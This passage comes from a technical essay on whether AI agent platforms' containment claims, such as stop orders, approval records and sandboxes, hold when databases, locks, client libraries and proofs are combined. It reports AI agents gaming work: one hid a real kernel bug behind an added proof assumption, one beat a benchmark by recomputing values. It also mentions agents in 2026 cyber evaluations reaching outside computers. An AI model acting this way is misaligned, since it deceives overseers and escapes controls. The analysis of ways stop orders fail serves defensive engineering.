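Orkes has since released version 1.1.19-rc.13, which it says resolves every remaining issue in the report. The company had already fixed many issues, so this may well be true, but Jepsen's tests came before this build. A developer who wants to store approvals in ParticleDB should therefore rerun the tests for lost writes and lost updates first.

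### What Conductor needs from its database

Conductor's servers and workers keep no lasting data, so operators can kill and restart them at any time. The database and the queue hold the state of every workflow, and in version 5.3.2 both had to preserve every acknowledged write. Version 5.4.0 added an option to use less reliable storage for all queues except the main one, the decider queue.

The open-source edition, Conductor OSS, depends on a third component, a distributed lock. Its documentation lists the lock as required in production, to prevent two servers from deciding the next step of the same workflow at once. Operators can use Redis or ZooKeeper for the lock. Conductor OSS adds fencing tokens, which Kleppmann recommended as the remedy for expired locks.

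The following example shows how a database fault could undermine a containment claim even if Conductor worked perfectly. It is again an inference, based on how the open-source edition recovers from a restart.

1. A worker pays an approved refund and reports that the task is complete.
2. Conductor saves this result, and the database acknowledges the write.
3. The database loses the write.
4. The Conductor server restarts and resumes from the last state it can find, in which nobody has paid the refund.
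5. Conductor gives the task to a worker again.

If the lost write were instead the one that created the workflow, Conductor would have nothing to run. From outside, this would look the same as the forgotten workflows that Kingsbury found, although the cause would be in a different product. A guarantee such as "every started workflow ends" therefore depends on an unstated condition about the database, and the customer may be the only one who can check it.

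Orkes wrote ParticleDB 1.0.0 to serve Conductor's particular queries faster than its earlier combination of Redis and PostgreSQL. The company used it as the database for some of its Conductor clusters, and a few customers did the same. Together with the lost writes in the later report, this may look like evidence that those clusters were losing workflows.

The two reports do not support that conclusion. Kingsbury tested Conductor with PostgreSQL, so ParticleDB did not cause the three serious faults. He tested ParticleDB from version 1.1.4 onwards, after a major refactoring that added data types, query features and a new network protocol. Orkes and its customers continued to run 1.0.0, which had far fewer features, and the new code may have introduced many of the faults. The builds he received could not copy data between servers, which ParticleDB offers only in its enterprise cloud version,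 so the ParticleDB report covers only single servers.

The reports also provide no reassurance about those clusters, because neither analysis covers Conductor running on ParticleDB 1.0.0. A customer with that combination could not cite the Conductor report as evidence about the database, or the ParticleDB report as evidence about version 1.0.0. Even a perfect result for Conductor on PostgreSQL would be weak evidence about Conductor on a database that might not keep every acknowledged write.

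Developers can avoid part of this chain. InfoQ's *Implementing Durable Workflows on Postgres Without an External Orchestrator* describes how to keep the queue, the progress of each workflow and the pending human approvals in PostgreSQL. The database's rule against duplicate keys prevents the same step from being recorded twice. Developers then have to check the guarantees of fewer components, though everything depends on one database and its settings.

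### Are bugs in early versions a fair criticism?

Engineers sometimes dismiss findings like these because new software always has bugs. The best support for this view comes from *Capela dda5892* (Kingsbury, 2025), which tested early builds of Capela, a programming environment that stores a program's data automatically. Capela's developers hope this will make programs shorter and easier for both engineers and language models to understand.

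Kingsbury reported 22 issues in Capela, 19 of which occurred without injected faults. In one build, loops silently skipped their contents. Stored objects disappeared and came back, and a 20-second run on three healthy servers produced 50 lost updates among 1,633 successful transactions. One fault returned in a later build after the developers had fixed it. Kingsbury stressed that these problems were normal for software at such an early stage. Capela had no outside users, and its developers had made no public claims during the tests. Its website went online one day before the report.

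Other young products have recovered from worse problems. Jepsen's *All Posts* reports that development builds of Redis-Raft, a version of Redis that copies data between servers, lost all their data whenever a standby server took over. The developers fixed all but one of the 21 issues. Orkes deserves similar credit for paying for two public reports on its own products and fixing most of the problems they described. Fewer companies would commission such reports if every report counted against them.

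Older systems had faults too. Conductor's code has been public since 2016, but the tested version still abandoned workflows. RavenDB was at version 6.0.2 when Jepsen found that its "ACID" transactions allowed lost updates on a single healthy server. PostgreSQL's fault at the Serializable level lasted for nine years. A version number, high or low, is therefore weak evidence of whether a guarantee holds.

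ParticleDB also differs from Capela in what its makers had told the public. Orkes had only soft-launched the new versions and was preparing a broader release, which makes the bugs easier to excuse. But the website described the guarantees as already in place, so a platform developer who read it in May 2026 could have copied "Full ACID" into a safety case.

"Formally proven" is harder to defend than the other claims. Bug fixes may make "Full ACID" true of later versions, because it describes how the database behaves, but they can't supply a proof that was claimed to exist already. Jepsen calls ParticleDB a database "built for and with AI", but its report doesn't compare AI-written code with code by human programmers, so the 96 issues don't show whether AI made the product less reliable.

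Developers considering ParticleDB that spring could have found out that something was wrong without Jepsen, either by asking Orkes for the TLA+ specification or by running ordinary queries from one client on one server. Such queries were enough to expose most of the issues in the report, even with no faults.

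## Why can components that keep their guarantees still form an unsafe whole?

Even if suppliers fixed every fault that Jepsen has reported, so that each component kept its guarantee, the imagined platform could still be unsafe. Most guarantees hold only if the component's surroundings behave in a certain way, and those surroundings are mostly other components.

etcd, for example, keeps its copies of the data in agreement using a protocol called Raft, which relies on each server's disk to keep whatever the disk has confirmed as saved. Brooker (2026), in *Animations for System Builders*, notes that a Raft cluster can lose writes if even one member's storage confirms a save that it has not made. The Raft software would be working as designed, but the disk would have failed to provide something it needed.

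### How conditional promises fit together

Rely-guarantee reasoning is a method for checking such dependencies. An engineer specifies that each component provides G (its guarantee) as long as its surroundings provide R (its rely). To combine components, the engineer must show that each R is supplied by another component's G. Any R that no component supplies becomes a condition on the whole system, and someone outside the system must ensure that it holds.

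The double refund happened because each worker relied on no one else adding a payment under the same approval between its search and its commit, and nothing guaranteed that. A truly serializable database guarantees it in effect, but at PostgreSQL's default isolation level no part of the platform does, even though the database behaves as its manual describes for that level.

Components often rely on each other's guarantees, which looks like circular reasoning. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses a small example to show when such reasoning is sound. Processes C and D each publish a number that starts at 0, and each process repeatedly copies the other's number.

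If both numbers start at 0, the two processes' guarantees are enough to prove that they are always 0. C guarantees that its number stays at 0 as long as D's is 0, and D guarantees the same in return. For either number to change, one process would have to change its number first, while the other's was still 0, and that would break its guarantee. If both numbers had started at 5 and stayed there, the processes would still have kept their guarantees, because the guarantees would never have applied, but the numbers would never have been 0.

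Suppose the claim is instead that both numbers will eventually become 1. C's number will become 1 if D's does, and D's will if C's does. Both guarantees hold, but the numbers stay at 0 forever because neither process changes its number first.

"Always 0" is a safety property. If it fails, it fails at a particular instant, so an engineer can ask which process broke it first. "Eventually 1" is a liveness property, a claim that something will happen. No single instant shows that it has failed, so reasoning about which process broke its promise first doesn't work. Stop orders involve both kinds of property.

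It can take some work to show that one component's guarantee provides what another relies on. Metadata's *Composition and Modular Verification of TLA+ specs* (2026), by the computer scientist Murat Demirbas, describes a producer that passes numbered messages one at a time to a consumer, which relies on always receiving the next number. Demirbas checked this against every conceivable combination of values, and the checking program found a counterexample in which the producer was about to send message 5 to a consumer that expected message 0.

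That situation can't arise in a real run, because the producer never gets more than one message ahead. But Demirbas had to establish this separately and add it to the argument. A platform developer who buys a component may not be able to do the same, because such facts often concern the component's internal workings.

### A retry loop that never recovers

In Metadata's *Metastability as a failed conditional discharge of rely-guarantee composition* (2026), Demirbas applied the method to a common kind of outage, the retry storm. His model has a server and a retrier, which represents all the clients and resends a request if the answer takes too long. In each round, the server can process 3 requests and at most 2 new ones arrive, so it has spare capacity. Requests time out after 2 rounds.

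At 3 requests per round, the server needs 2 rounds to clear 6 requests. The threshold is therefore 6, and the retrier treats any unanswered requests beyond that number as late. It spreads the duplicates over the 2 rounds of the timeout:

duplicates per round = (unanswered requests − 6) / 2, rounded down, and never below 0

The server divides its capacity between original requests and duplicates according to how many of each are waiting. Any work on a duplicate is wasted. The two components make these promises:

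- The retrier sends no duplicates as long as at most 6 original requests are waiting.
- The server keeps the backlog at 6 or below, provided that it starts there and that new requests and duplicates stay within the agreed limits.

Demirbas represents a sudden surge by starting the model with a backlog already in the queue.

| | Starting backlog of 5 | Starting backlog of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates per round, by the formula | 0 | (18 − 6) / 2 = 6 |
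| New requests per round | At most 2 | At most 2 |
| Server capacity per round | 3 | 3 |
| Outcome | The system recovers | The backlog grows past 50 |

With a backlog of 5, the promises support each other. The backlog is below the threshold, so the retrier sends no duplicates, which keeps the backlog below the threshold in each later round. With a backlog of 18, the retrier sends 6 or 7 duplicates per round, about three times the number of new customer requests. The server soon completes only one useful request per round and spends the rest of its capacity on duplicates.

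Both guarantees held during the collapse. The retrier was guaranteed to send no duplicates only if at most 6 requests were waiting, and more than 6 were. The server was guaranteed to keep the backlog small only if it was already small, which it never was. An engineer who tested each component against its guarantee would find no fault in either.

The argument stops applying at the threshold, but the collapse begins at a slightly larger backlog. With a backlog of 7, the formula still rounds down to zero duplicates, so the system would recover even though neither guarantee covers that case.

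*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A failure is metastable if a temporary shock starts it and the system sustains it after the shock ends. The paper calls the underlying faults "sins of composition" because each part acts to stabilise itself and thereby destabilises another. It proves that every such failure requires a cycle of parts that can destabilise each other in this way, although a cycle doesn't always lead to a failure.

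Farahbakhsh and colleagues also suggest two remedies for retry storms. The retrier can wait longer after each failed attempt, or the server can process original requests before duplicates. They prefer the change to the server because it avoids the extra delay.

Brooker, who works at Amazon Web Services (AWS), recorded metastable failures in real products because some engineers doubt that well-tested products have them. In one test, etcd handled 500 reads a second comfortably until a spike to 1,000 made it spend more time clearing unused memory. That left less processor time for reads, and etcd did not recover without intervention. A surge of writes also caused a lasting overload, because busy servers looked unavailable and applications sent their requests again. Brooker found a similar effect in PostgreSQL 16 on a single machine. Isaacs, Aghayev and colleagues count metastable failures among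 the causes of 4 out of 15 major AWS outages in a decade.

On the imagined platform, an operator may therefore be unable to give a stop order just when it is needed. If the stop flag is in etcd, the order is a write that has to compete with requests from several hundred agents that are all retrying. etcd would still meet its guarantee of strict serializability, which covers the results of operations but not whether they finish in time.

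These methods of reasoning about combinations also hold only under certain conditions. Farahbakhsh and colleagues' proof assumes that simultaneous actions by several parts are serializable. *Rely-Guarantee Reasoning for Causally Consistent Shared Memory*, by Lahav, Dongol and Wehrheim, says that researchers originally developed rely-guarantee reasoning for sequentially consistent memory, in which all programs observe reads and writes in one common order. The paper extends the method to weaker kinds of memory, but an engineer who applies the original version to a database with stale reads may prove something false.

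### A lock that cannot protect the file

Jepsen's *etcd 3.4.3* (2020) found etcd's reads, writes and transactions sound but called its locks "fundamentally unsafe". A client must keep renewing a lease to hold an etcd lock. With leases of one to three seconds, two clients generally held the same lock at once within a few minutes of testing, even in healthy clusters. Jepsen then used the locks to protect updates to a set of numbers. With five processes, two-second leases and a pause every five seconds, about 18% of the acknowledged updates disappeared.

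A bug made this worse. If a client's lease expired while it was waiting for the lock, etcd could still grant it the lock. The etcd team fixed the bug, and longer leases also help, but neither change removes the problem. Even a lock service that never gave the lock to two clients at once could not prevent the following sequence:

| Moment | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Worker 1 takes the lock and sends a change to the customer database |
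| 2 | The network delays the message, and worker 1 crashes |
| 3 | The lock expires, and etcd grants it to worker 2 |
| 4 | Worker 2 sends its own change, which the database accepts |
| 5 | Worker 1's message arrives and overwrites worker 2's change |

Worker 1 held the lock when it sent the message, and the database carried out a valid request. The plan relied on the database receiving changes only from the current lock holder, which no component guaranteed. The etcd team acknowledged in its reply to Jepsen that a lock ensures mutual exclusion only for data inside etcd, and only if transactions check revision numbers.

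The remedy is the fencing token that Kleppmann recommended, a number that increases with every new lock holder. The revision that etcd assigns to the lock's record already increases this way, so it can serve as the token. If each worker sent this number with its change, the database could reject worker 1's change at moment 5.

Fencing tokens work because the check happens where the change takes effect, so the database has to support them. If an outside payment service can't compare tokens, the developer needs another safeguard, such as a unique ID for each refund that the service will accept only once. Fencing tokens also don't make a series of changes atomic, so a worker that crashes after the first of two changes leaves the job half done.

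A similar sequence contributed to a large outage at AWS in October 2025. Several copies of a program called the DNS Enactor were applying plans for the internet addresses of DynamoDB, Amazon's hosted database. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, one copy checked for newer plans but ran so slowly that the check was out of date by the time it applied an old plan. Another copy then followed its clean-up rule and deleted the old plan, which was in use, leaving DynamoDB with no addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* dates the event from 11:48 p.m. on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day.

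### A client library that sends orders twice

Applications usually access etcd through a client library. *jetcd 0.8.2* (Kingsbury, 2024) traced several apparent violations of etcd's guarantees to jetcd, the official library for Java. If a server crashed or the network lost a message, jetcd could resend a transaction without telling the application, even though the first copy might have taken effect.

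In one test, an application made a single call to set a value to 11. Network recordings show that jetcd sent the request twice, 29.10 and 31.94 seconds into the test. Between the two requests, another transaction read the 11 and replaced it with 20. The second request then set the value back to 11, erasing the later changes. etcd correctly carried out every request it received, but to the application this looked like a lost update, which etcd is supposed to prevent.

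The same fault could cancel a stop order on the imagined platform:

| Moment | What happens | Flag in etcd |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | After maintenance, an operator sets the flag to "run". etcd stores the value, but a server crashes before it can reply | run |
| 2 | Another operator sees agents misbehaving and sets the flag to "stop". etcd confirms this | stop |
| 3 | jetcd, which has had no reply to the first request, sends it again | run |

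Every worker that now reads the flag receives the latest value, "run", and continues. Claim B (no new action after a stop order) is false, even though the flag is linearizable.

The developer could make the write conditional, so that etcd sets the flag to "run" only if nobody has changed it since the operator last read it. etcd would then reject the second copy, and the stop order would survive. However, conditional writes caused a different problem in Kingsbury's tests. The first copy changed the record, so the second copy failed its condition, and jetcd told the application that the write had failed. An operator who saw this message might think the agents were still stopped when they had resumed.

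Jepsen reported these problems to both projects in 2022. The etcd team attributed one report to jetcd and closed another as a probable mistake by Jepsen. Nobody followed up on the report to jetcd, and it eventually closed automatically. The fault affected versions from December 2021 to at least May 2024, although Kingsbury could reproduce it in under a minute and users could avoid it by turning off retries.

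Kingsbury argues that, for an application, the system is the client and the servers together. The faulty versions of jetcd appeared almost two years after Jepsen's good result for etcd 3.4.3. A company could therefore have kept the version of etcd that Jepsen tested and still lost the guarantee by updating its client library.

### Permissions that someone has withdrawn

Google's permission system, Zanzibar, shows what it takes to make such a combination work. As Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, explain, it decides who may see what in services such as Drive, Photos and YouTube. Its designers wanted to prevent what they call the "new enemy" problem:

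1. Alice removes Bob from the list of people who may read a document.
2. She asks Charlie to add new text to it.
3. Bob opens the document. If the permission check uses an old copy of the list, he can read the new text.

An old copy of the list does little harm while the document stays the same, because Bob could already have read that text. The harm comes from applying an old permission to new content. Zanzibar also cannot detect that the two changes are connected, since Alice may have asked Charlie by phone.

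Zanzibar therefore relies on its database, Google's Spanner, to timestamp every change and to give any change that follows from an earlier one a later timestamp. Pang and colleagues call this external consistency. Serializability alone would not be enough, because the database could still place Charlie's edit before Alice's removal of Bob.

Correct timestamps don't stop a server from using an old copy of the data. Reading the latest data for every check would solve this, but Pang and colleagues considered it too slow for a system that handles millions of checks a second in data centres around the world. Instead, they use a token called a zookie, which contains a timestamp.

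Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's access list at time 10 and Charlie saves new text at time 20. The document service then obtains a zookie for time 20 and stores it with the text. When Bob tries to open the document, the service sends the zookie with its permission check. Zanzibar may use any copy of the list from time 20 or later, all of which include Bob's removal.

This works only if the document service stores the zookie and sends it with each check, so Zanzibar's guarantee depends on the services that use it as well as on Spanner. Without a zookie, Zanzibar can use a somewhat older copy, perhaps from time 8, when Bob still had access. Pang and colleagues report that Zanzibar was available more than 99.999% of the time over three years, but that figure is no evidence that every service sent the right zookie.

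The imagined platform has the same problem if the company withdraws an agent's access to a customer's file and an employee then adds new bank details to it. The problem can also affect a stop order. An operator might stop the agents, receive a confirmation and phone a colleague to say that she can now correct the accounts by hand. If one worker is still using an old copy of the stop flag, it may change an account while the colleague is correcting it.

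### What a stop order needs

Claim B is a safety property because it becomes false as soon as a worker starts an action after a stop order. But it is also true if no stop order ever gets through, so it doesn't show that anyone can stop the agents. The company needs two more claims. The first is that operators can give a stop order at any time. *Can we have reachability properties in TLA⁺?* (Helwer, 2026) discusses a similar claim, "I can always shut down the computer", which is about what is possible, even if nobody ever does it. The second, a liveness property, is that actions already under way will eventually end after a stop order.

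For a correct flag to have these effects, several other things must be true:

| Condition | How it can fail | Who must ensure it |
|---|---|---|
| The order reaches the flag | Retries overload etcd, and the operator's write times out | The platform developer, by limiting retries and reserving capacity |
| The order remains in force | A delayed or repeated "run" overwrites it | The client library's makers and the platform developer |
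| Workers read the current flag | A worker keeps its own copy or requests faster reads that may be out of date | etcd, if the developer keeps the default setting |
| Workers that get no answer do not act | A worker continues with the last value it saw | The platform developer |
| No action follows an outdated check | A worker reads "run", freezes, and pays after the stop order | The service that carries out the action |
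| Every route to an action includes the check | The workflow engine gives a retry to a program that never reads the flag | The platform developer |

etcd's guarantee covers only the reading of the current flag, and even that depends on a setting. etcd's option for faster but possibly outdated reads has the name `serializable`, which a developer could easily mistake for the safer choice.

The outdated check is the hardest to prevent, because a worker can freeze after any check it makes. Fencing tokens suggest a solution. The company could put a gateway in front of the payment service and label every payment request with the number of the current period of operation. A stop order would raise the lowest number the gateway accepts. Once the minimum was 8, the gateway would refuse a request from period 7, however long the worker had been frozen. The gateway might also freeze between checking a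 request and forwarding it, so it should confirm the stop order only after dealing with every request that has already passed the check.

In this design, the stop order takes effect at the gateway, so an operator who wants to stop refunds, subscription changes and emails needs confirmation from each service that carries them out. The bank may also still be processing a payment that the gateway forwarded a moment earlier. An accurate version of claim B would be that no gateway forwards another action once all of them have confirmed the stop order.

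Because workers must not act without an answer, any failure of etcd stops the whole platform. High availability was one of the main goals for Google's Zanzibar for the same reason, since its client services have to refuse access if they get no answer. A company with a less reliable store may be tempted to let workers use the last known value for a few minutes. That would keep refunds moving during an outage, but a stop order might have no effect during those minutes.

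The company can test much of this directly. A tester could pause a worker just after it has read "run", give a stop order, wait for the confirmation and then let the worker continue. If the customer still receives the money, claim B is false, even if etcd has passed all its own tests.

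## Does a mathematical proof of a component settle the matter?

A tester can pause a worker at only a few of the millions of moments when it could freeze. Formal verification can cover them all with a mathematical proof about every possible run. The proof shows that a piece of code, or a model of it, meets a particular specification under stated assumptions. Readers need to know all three to judge the proof, so the label "formally proven" on ParticleDB meant little without a published specification.

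### How a proof covers every input

*Stop Handcrafting Your Engine! GenDB-V* (Lao and Trummer, 2026) explains the method with a query that counts the readings above a threshold k. The specification requires the answer to equal the number of rows whose value is greater than k. The program reads one row at a time and adds 1 to a counter whenever the value exceeds k. The proof depends on the fact that, after any number of rows i, the counter equals the number of values above k among those i rows.

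1. Before the program has looked at any rows, the counter is 0, so the statement is true.
2. If the statement is true after i rows, it is also true after the next row, because the program adds 1 exactly when that row's value is above k.
3. After the last row, the statement covers the whole table, so the counter equals the answer that the specification requires.

For the values 5, 5, 9 and 0 and a threshold of 4, the answer is 3. A test would check only that case, whereas the proof covers every table and every threshold. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms each step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. But if the user wanted readings of *at least* k, the program would be wrong even though the proof was valid, and the checker couldn't detect the mistake.

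### What the seL4 proof takes for granted

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart from each other. Its developers proved that its C code behaves as specified. They list what they had to assume in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

| Area | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on ARM processors are correct |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a correct starting state |
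| Hardware | It works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Caches and address translation | The kernel's low-level code manages them correctly |
| Devices | None that can write directly to memory overwrites the kernel |
| Hidden channels | The model includes every way for information to leak (needed only for the proof of confidentiality) |

The developers know that the last assumption is false, because the model omits leaks through timing. Their confidentiality proof therefore holds only for the channels in the model.

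The original paper, *seL4*, also assumed that the compiler was correct. On some processors, an automatic tool now removes that assumption by checking the compiled program against the C code, if the developer uses the right compiler settings. The kernel's configuration matters too. According to seL4's *Which code is verified?*, an older forum answer, the proof covered one combination of options for one processor and did not cover a kernel with debugging turned on.

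The developers argue that such a list is an advantage because a reviewer can concentrate on a few specific points instead of thousands of lines of code. This is reasonable, but the customer must check some of those points. If a company adds a network card that can write directly to memory, it must verify the card's driver. Otherwise the proof no longer applies to its system, because the driver's correct behaviour is part of the kernel's rely, in rely-guarantee terms.

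### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined how well such assumptions hold up in three research prototypes. Two of them, IronFleet and Verdi, keep copies of data in agreement across several servers. The third, Chapar, is a distributed key-value store (a simple database that keeps values under names). The researchers read the code and documentation, and ran the systems with a tool that duplicated network messages, interrupted disk writes and caused operating-system errors. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

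| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | |
| Unverified code between the verified part and the network or disk | 11 | Verdi deleted its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at that moment lost data |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require a repeated request to take effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported programs as verified after the prover had crashed |

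The gap in IronFleet's specification is the most relevant to the double refund. IronFleet filtered out repeated requests, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that linearizability, as they understood it, did not include protection against repeated requests. A platform developer who read "proved linearizable" might still have expected a repeated refund request to pay out only once.

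Chapar's developers similarly defended their proof by saying that its guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes. But the actual servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages, so users could still read wrong data even though the theorem was true.

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, as the table shows, although they spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for such bugs. In a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, including etcd and Cassandra, they found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The comparison is loose, because the unverified systems had many more users and most were much larger. But there is good reason to expect a difference. Verified code can break its specification only if the programmer makes a mistake and a matching fault in the specification or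 the verifier hides it.

Fonseca and colleagues responded by building a set of tests for the edges of verified systems, which detects 13 of the 16 bugs. One of their tools deliberately introduces errors into the verified code and reruns the verifier. If the proof still passes, the specification probably lacks a requirement.

### Verified isolation at a cloud provider

AWS has since put a large proof into commercial use with its Nitro Isolation Engine, which separates the virtual machines of different customers who share a computer. The engine became generally available in June 2026 on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processors (InfoQ, 2026). The rest of the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, can reach customers' data only through this small component.

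Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced proofs that the engine behaves as specified, that one virtual machine's private data stays hidden from others, and that operations on one machine do not alter another's private state. He added the condition "providing our modelling assumptions are accurate". The models and proofs were about 260,000 lines long at the time, and Chong, Dockins and colleagues reported about 330,000 lines in 2026.

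In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, which is a broader claim than AWS has proved. The proofs cover the isolation engine's operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Chong and colleagues list handling attached devices and virtual interrupts as future work. Saidi says that testing remains essential and that AWS plans to let outsiders inspect the code and the proofs.

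If the imagined platform ran each agent in its own virtual machine on these servers, the proofs would be strong evidence that one agent could not read another's memory through the verified operations. They would not support claim D (the agent cannot reach the internet), because isolation between virtual machines does not determine which network addresses each machine may contact.

### AI agents that write proofs

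Until recently, few developers could afford such proofs. According to Lao and Trummer, verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C took about 20 person-years. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel, in 102 days. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers or the two researchers' time.

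This proof avoids several of seL4's assumptions. It covers the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so it does not depend on the compiler. It also covers the boot code, the assembly code and a disk that writes directly to memory. The work exposed ten bugs in the kernel, one in a user program, one in the official model of the processor and one in a tool that translates that model. When the researchers changed the kernel, agents typically repaired the proofs in about 35 minutes, so keeping a proof up to date with every release is more realistic.

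The development runs to 1.6 million lines, but the checker confirms the proofs, so nobody has to read them. A person still has to make sure the final theorem has the intended meaning, and its statement depends on about 4,600 lines of the researchers' own definitions and a processor model of about 21,000 lines.

One version of a theorem about crash safety assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh disk after every crash, rather than with the data the crash had left on it. The theorem was true, so the checker accepted it, but it was worthless as evidence about crashes. An agent had noted the problem in a long design document, but the researchers had not read it in full and discovered the problem only when they asked whether all the work was finished. In another case, an agent that could not complete a proof changed the kernel and added an assumption that concealed a real bug.

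The finished theorem covers a sandbox for unverified programs. A program inside it cannot change files except those it inherited already open, so a containment claim based on the theorem would have to repeat that exception. The theorem does not guarantee that the system ever responds, and it does not rule out data leaking from one process to another.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich also tested their model of the hardware. They ran 77 small test cases on an emulator and, where possible, on a real circuit board and a simulated processor, then checked whether the model could reproduce the results. They found 35 discrepancies. For example, the model's disk handled requests in the order they arrived, but the emulator's disk could reorder them. The proof of the disk driver had been valid for a disk that kept requests in order, so they had to revise it after correcting the model.

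Lao and Trummer took more precautions against agents that weaken a specification. Their system, GenDB-V, generates the specification automatically, keeps it where the agents can't edit it, and rejects proofs with skipped steps. For $1,229, agents produced a verified database engine that answers any query in a subset of SQL over one set of tables. Lao and Trummer also examined code from a rival method that relies on tests instead of proofs. That code gave wrong answers on valid data for 16 of 28 kinds of query, and one program failed when an order had more than 64 lines.

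GenDB-V's engine only runs read-only queries, so its proof doesn't cover concurrent transactions or the loss of new writes. A developer could not use the proof to support claim A (no sensitive action without a recorded approval) or claim C (every action is in the log).

### Testing software that has a proof

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a direct test of software that AI agents had written and verified. Ten agents had rebuilt the compression library zlib in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. Among other things, they proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. In April 2026 the blogger had a Claude agent attack the program with more than 105 million automated test runs, after removing the proofs so that the agent would not give up early.

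The tests found no memory faults in the verified code, but they found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs. Lean (2026) released a fix on 14 April. The tests also found that a malformed archive could crash the program by exhausting its memory. That fault was in the code that reads archive files, about which the agents had proved nothing.

Compiler testing shows a similar pattern. Lao and Trummer cite a study whose testers reported 79 bugs in the C compiler GCC and 202 in LLVM. The testers found no bug that produced wrong code in the verified parts of a third compiler, CompCert, despite using about six years of processor time.

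The compression theorem is also weaker than it sounds. It does not require the compressed version to be smaller, so on its own it would hold for a program that left the data unchanged.

### Stoica's two gaps

Metadata's *HPTS 2026 (Day 1)* (2026) summarises an October 2026 keynote in which Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described two general problems of this sort. The requirement gap is the difference between what people intend and what they write down, and the model gap is the difference between a model of the world and the world itself.

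To illustrate the requirement gap, Stoica described an agent that had to build the fastest possible key-value store. One of its programs was six times as fast as anything before it. The benchmark used a fixed formula to generate each value from its key, so the program recomputed values on request instead of storing them.

His example of the model gap came from an essay by the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. On 5 October 1960, the American missile warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a massive attack. The radar was picking up its own signals reflected from the rising moon, which the system's designers had not allowed for.

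Stoica asked the audience whether they would think to specify that a key-value store must store values. Demirbas, who writes Metadata, answers that he would, and that such statements would be among the first he wrote. He thinks a specification should state requirements that most people consider too obvious to mention.

Demirbas is right about this example. An ordinary specification would require that reading a name returns whatever value v was last stored under it. The benchmark tried only values that followed the formula, but a proof must cover every v, so the agent's program would have failed. Still, the specialists who worked on IronFleet left out a property that many users expect, and those who worked on xv6 temporarily accepted an empty theorem. Specialists can therefore narrow the requirement gap, but they don't reliably close it.

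A better specification of the radar software at Thule would have helped only if the people who wrote it had thought of the moon. A proof could have covered every echo in their model, but only an observation could have shown that the model was incomplete. Stoica recommends continually revising both requirements and models as new evidence comes in.

### Which failures would a proof have prevented?

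A proof can remove nearly all doubt about whether the covered code contains a mistake that breaks its specification, even in sequences of events too rare for any test to produce. Doubts about the specification, the assumptions and the surrounding software remain. The difference is easy to see in failures that affected real products or the imagined platform:

| Failure | Would a proof of the component have prevented it? |
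|---|---|
| PostgreSQL's Serializable level allowed write skew for nine years | Yes, if the proof covered the actual code |
| A delayed Kafka command committed the wrong transaction | Yes, if the fault model included delayed and repeated messages |
| NATS JetStream lost acknowledged messages after a power failure | Only if the proof covered power failures at the default setting |
| The double refund on PostgreSQL's default level | No, because the database behaved as specified |
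| jetcd sent the same request to etcd twice | No, because a proof of etcd's servers would not cover the client library |
| Files left Claude Cowork through an approved address | No, because the filter let the traffic through as designed |

A developer who bought a verified database could spend much less time looking for faults like PostgreSQL's and more time checking the settings, the client library and the rules for workers. If the supplier published the proof's assumptions as openly as the seL4 project does, the developer would also know which conditions to test first.

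## What did the 2026 isolation failures show about sandboxes and networks?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered some of the assumptions behind their own test environments only after AI agents had reached other organisations' computers. Both companies were measuring how well their models could find and exploit software flaws, and they ran the models without the usual safeguards, which would have hidden the models' full ability. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), running models without these safeguards is safe only if the environment properly contains them.

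### What each barrier promises

A container is a group of programs to which the operating system shows only part of the computer. These programs should be unable to see or change anything outside the container. The kernel enforces this, and all the containers on a machine share one kernel. That kernel is usually Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code. Any one machine uses only some of them, but a flaw in code that containers can call may let a program escape.

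In iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a specialist in Linux and containers writes that "containers don't contain," blames flaws in the kernel, and adds that user namespaces, a common remedy, may make things worse. Containers do keep ordinary programs from interfering with each other by accident, so the claim is too harsh as a general rule. But that doesn't show they can contain an agent whose task is to exploit software flaws.

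A virtual machine runs its own kernel on hardware simulated by a hypervisor, so a program that takes over that kernel still controls only that virtual machine. To get further, the program must exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, the simulated devices or the processor. The hypervisor and simulated devices usually contain much less code than a full kernel, and AWS reduced that code further with the Nitro Isolation Engine.

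Only the network filter limits which outside addresses a program may contact.

| Barrier | Promise | Shared software it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Programs inside cannot see or change anything outside | The kernel, which every container on the machine uses |
| Virtual machine | The same, even if a program takes over the inner kernel | The hypervisor and its simulated devices |
| List of permitted addresses | Traffic leaves only for listed addresses | The filter and every service at a listed address |

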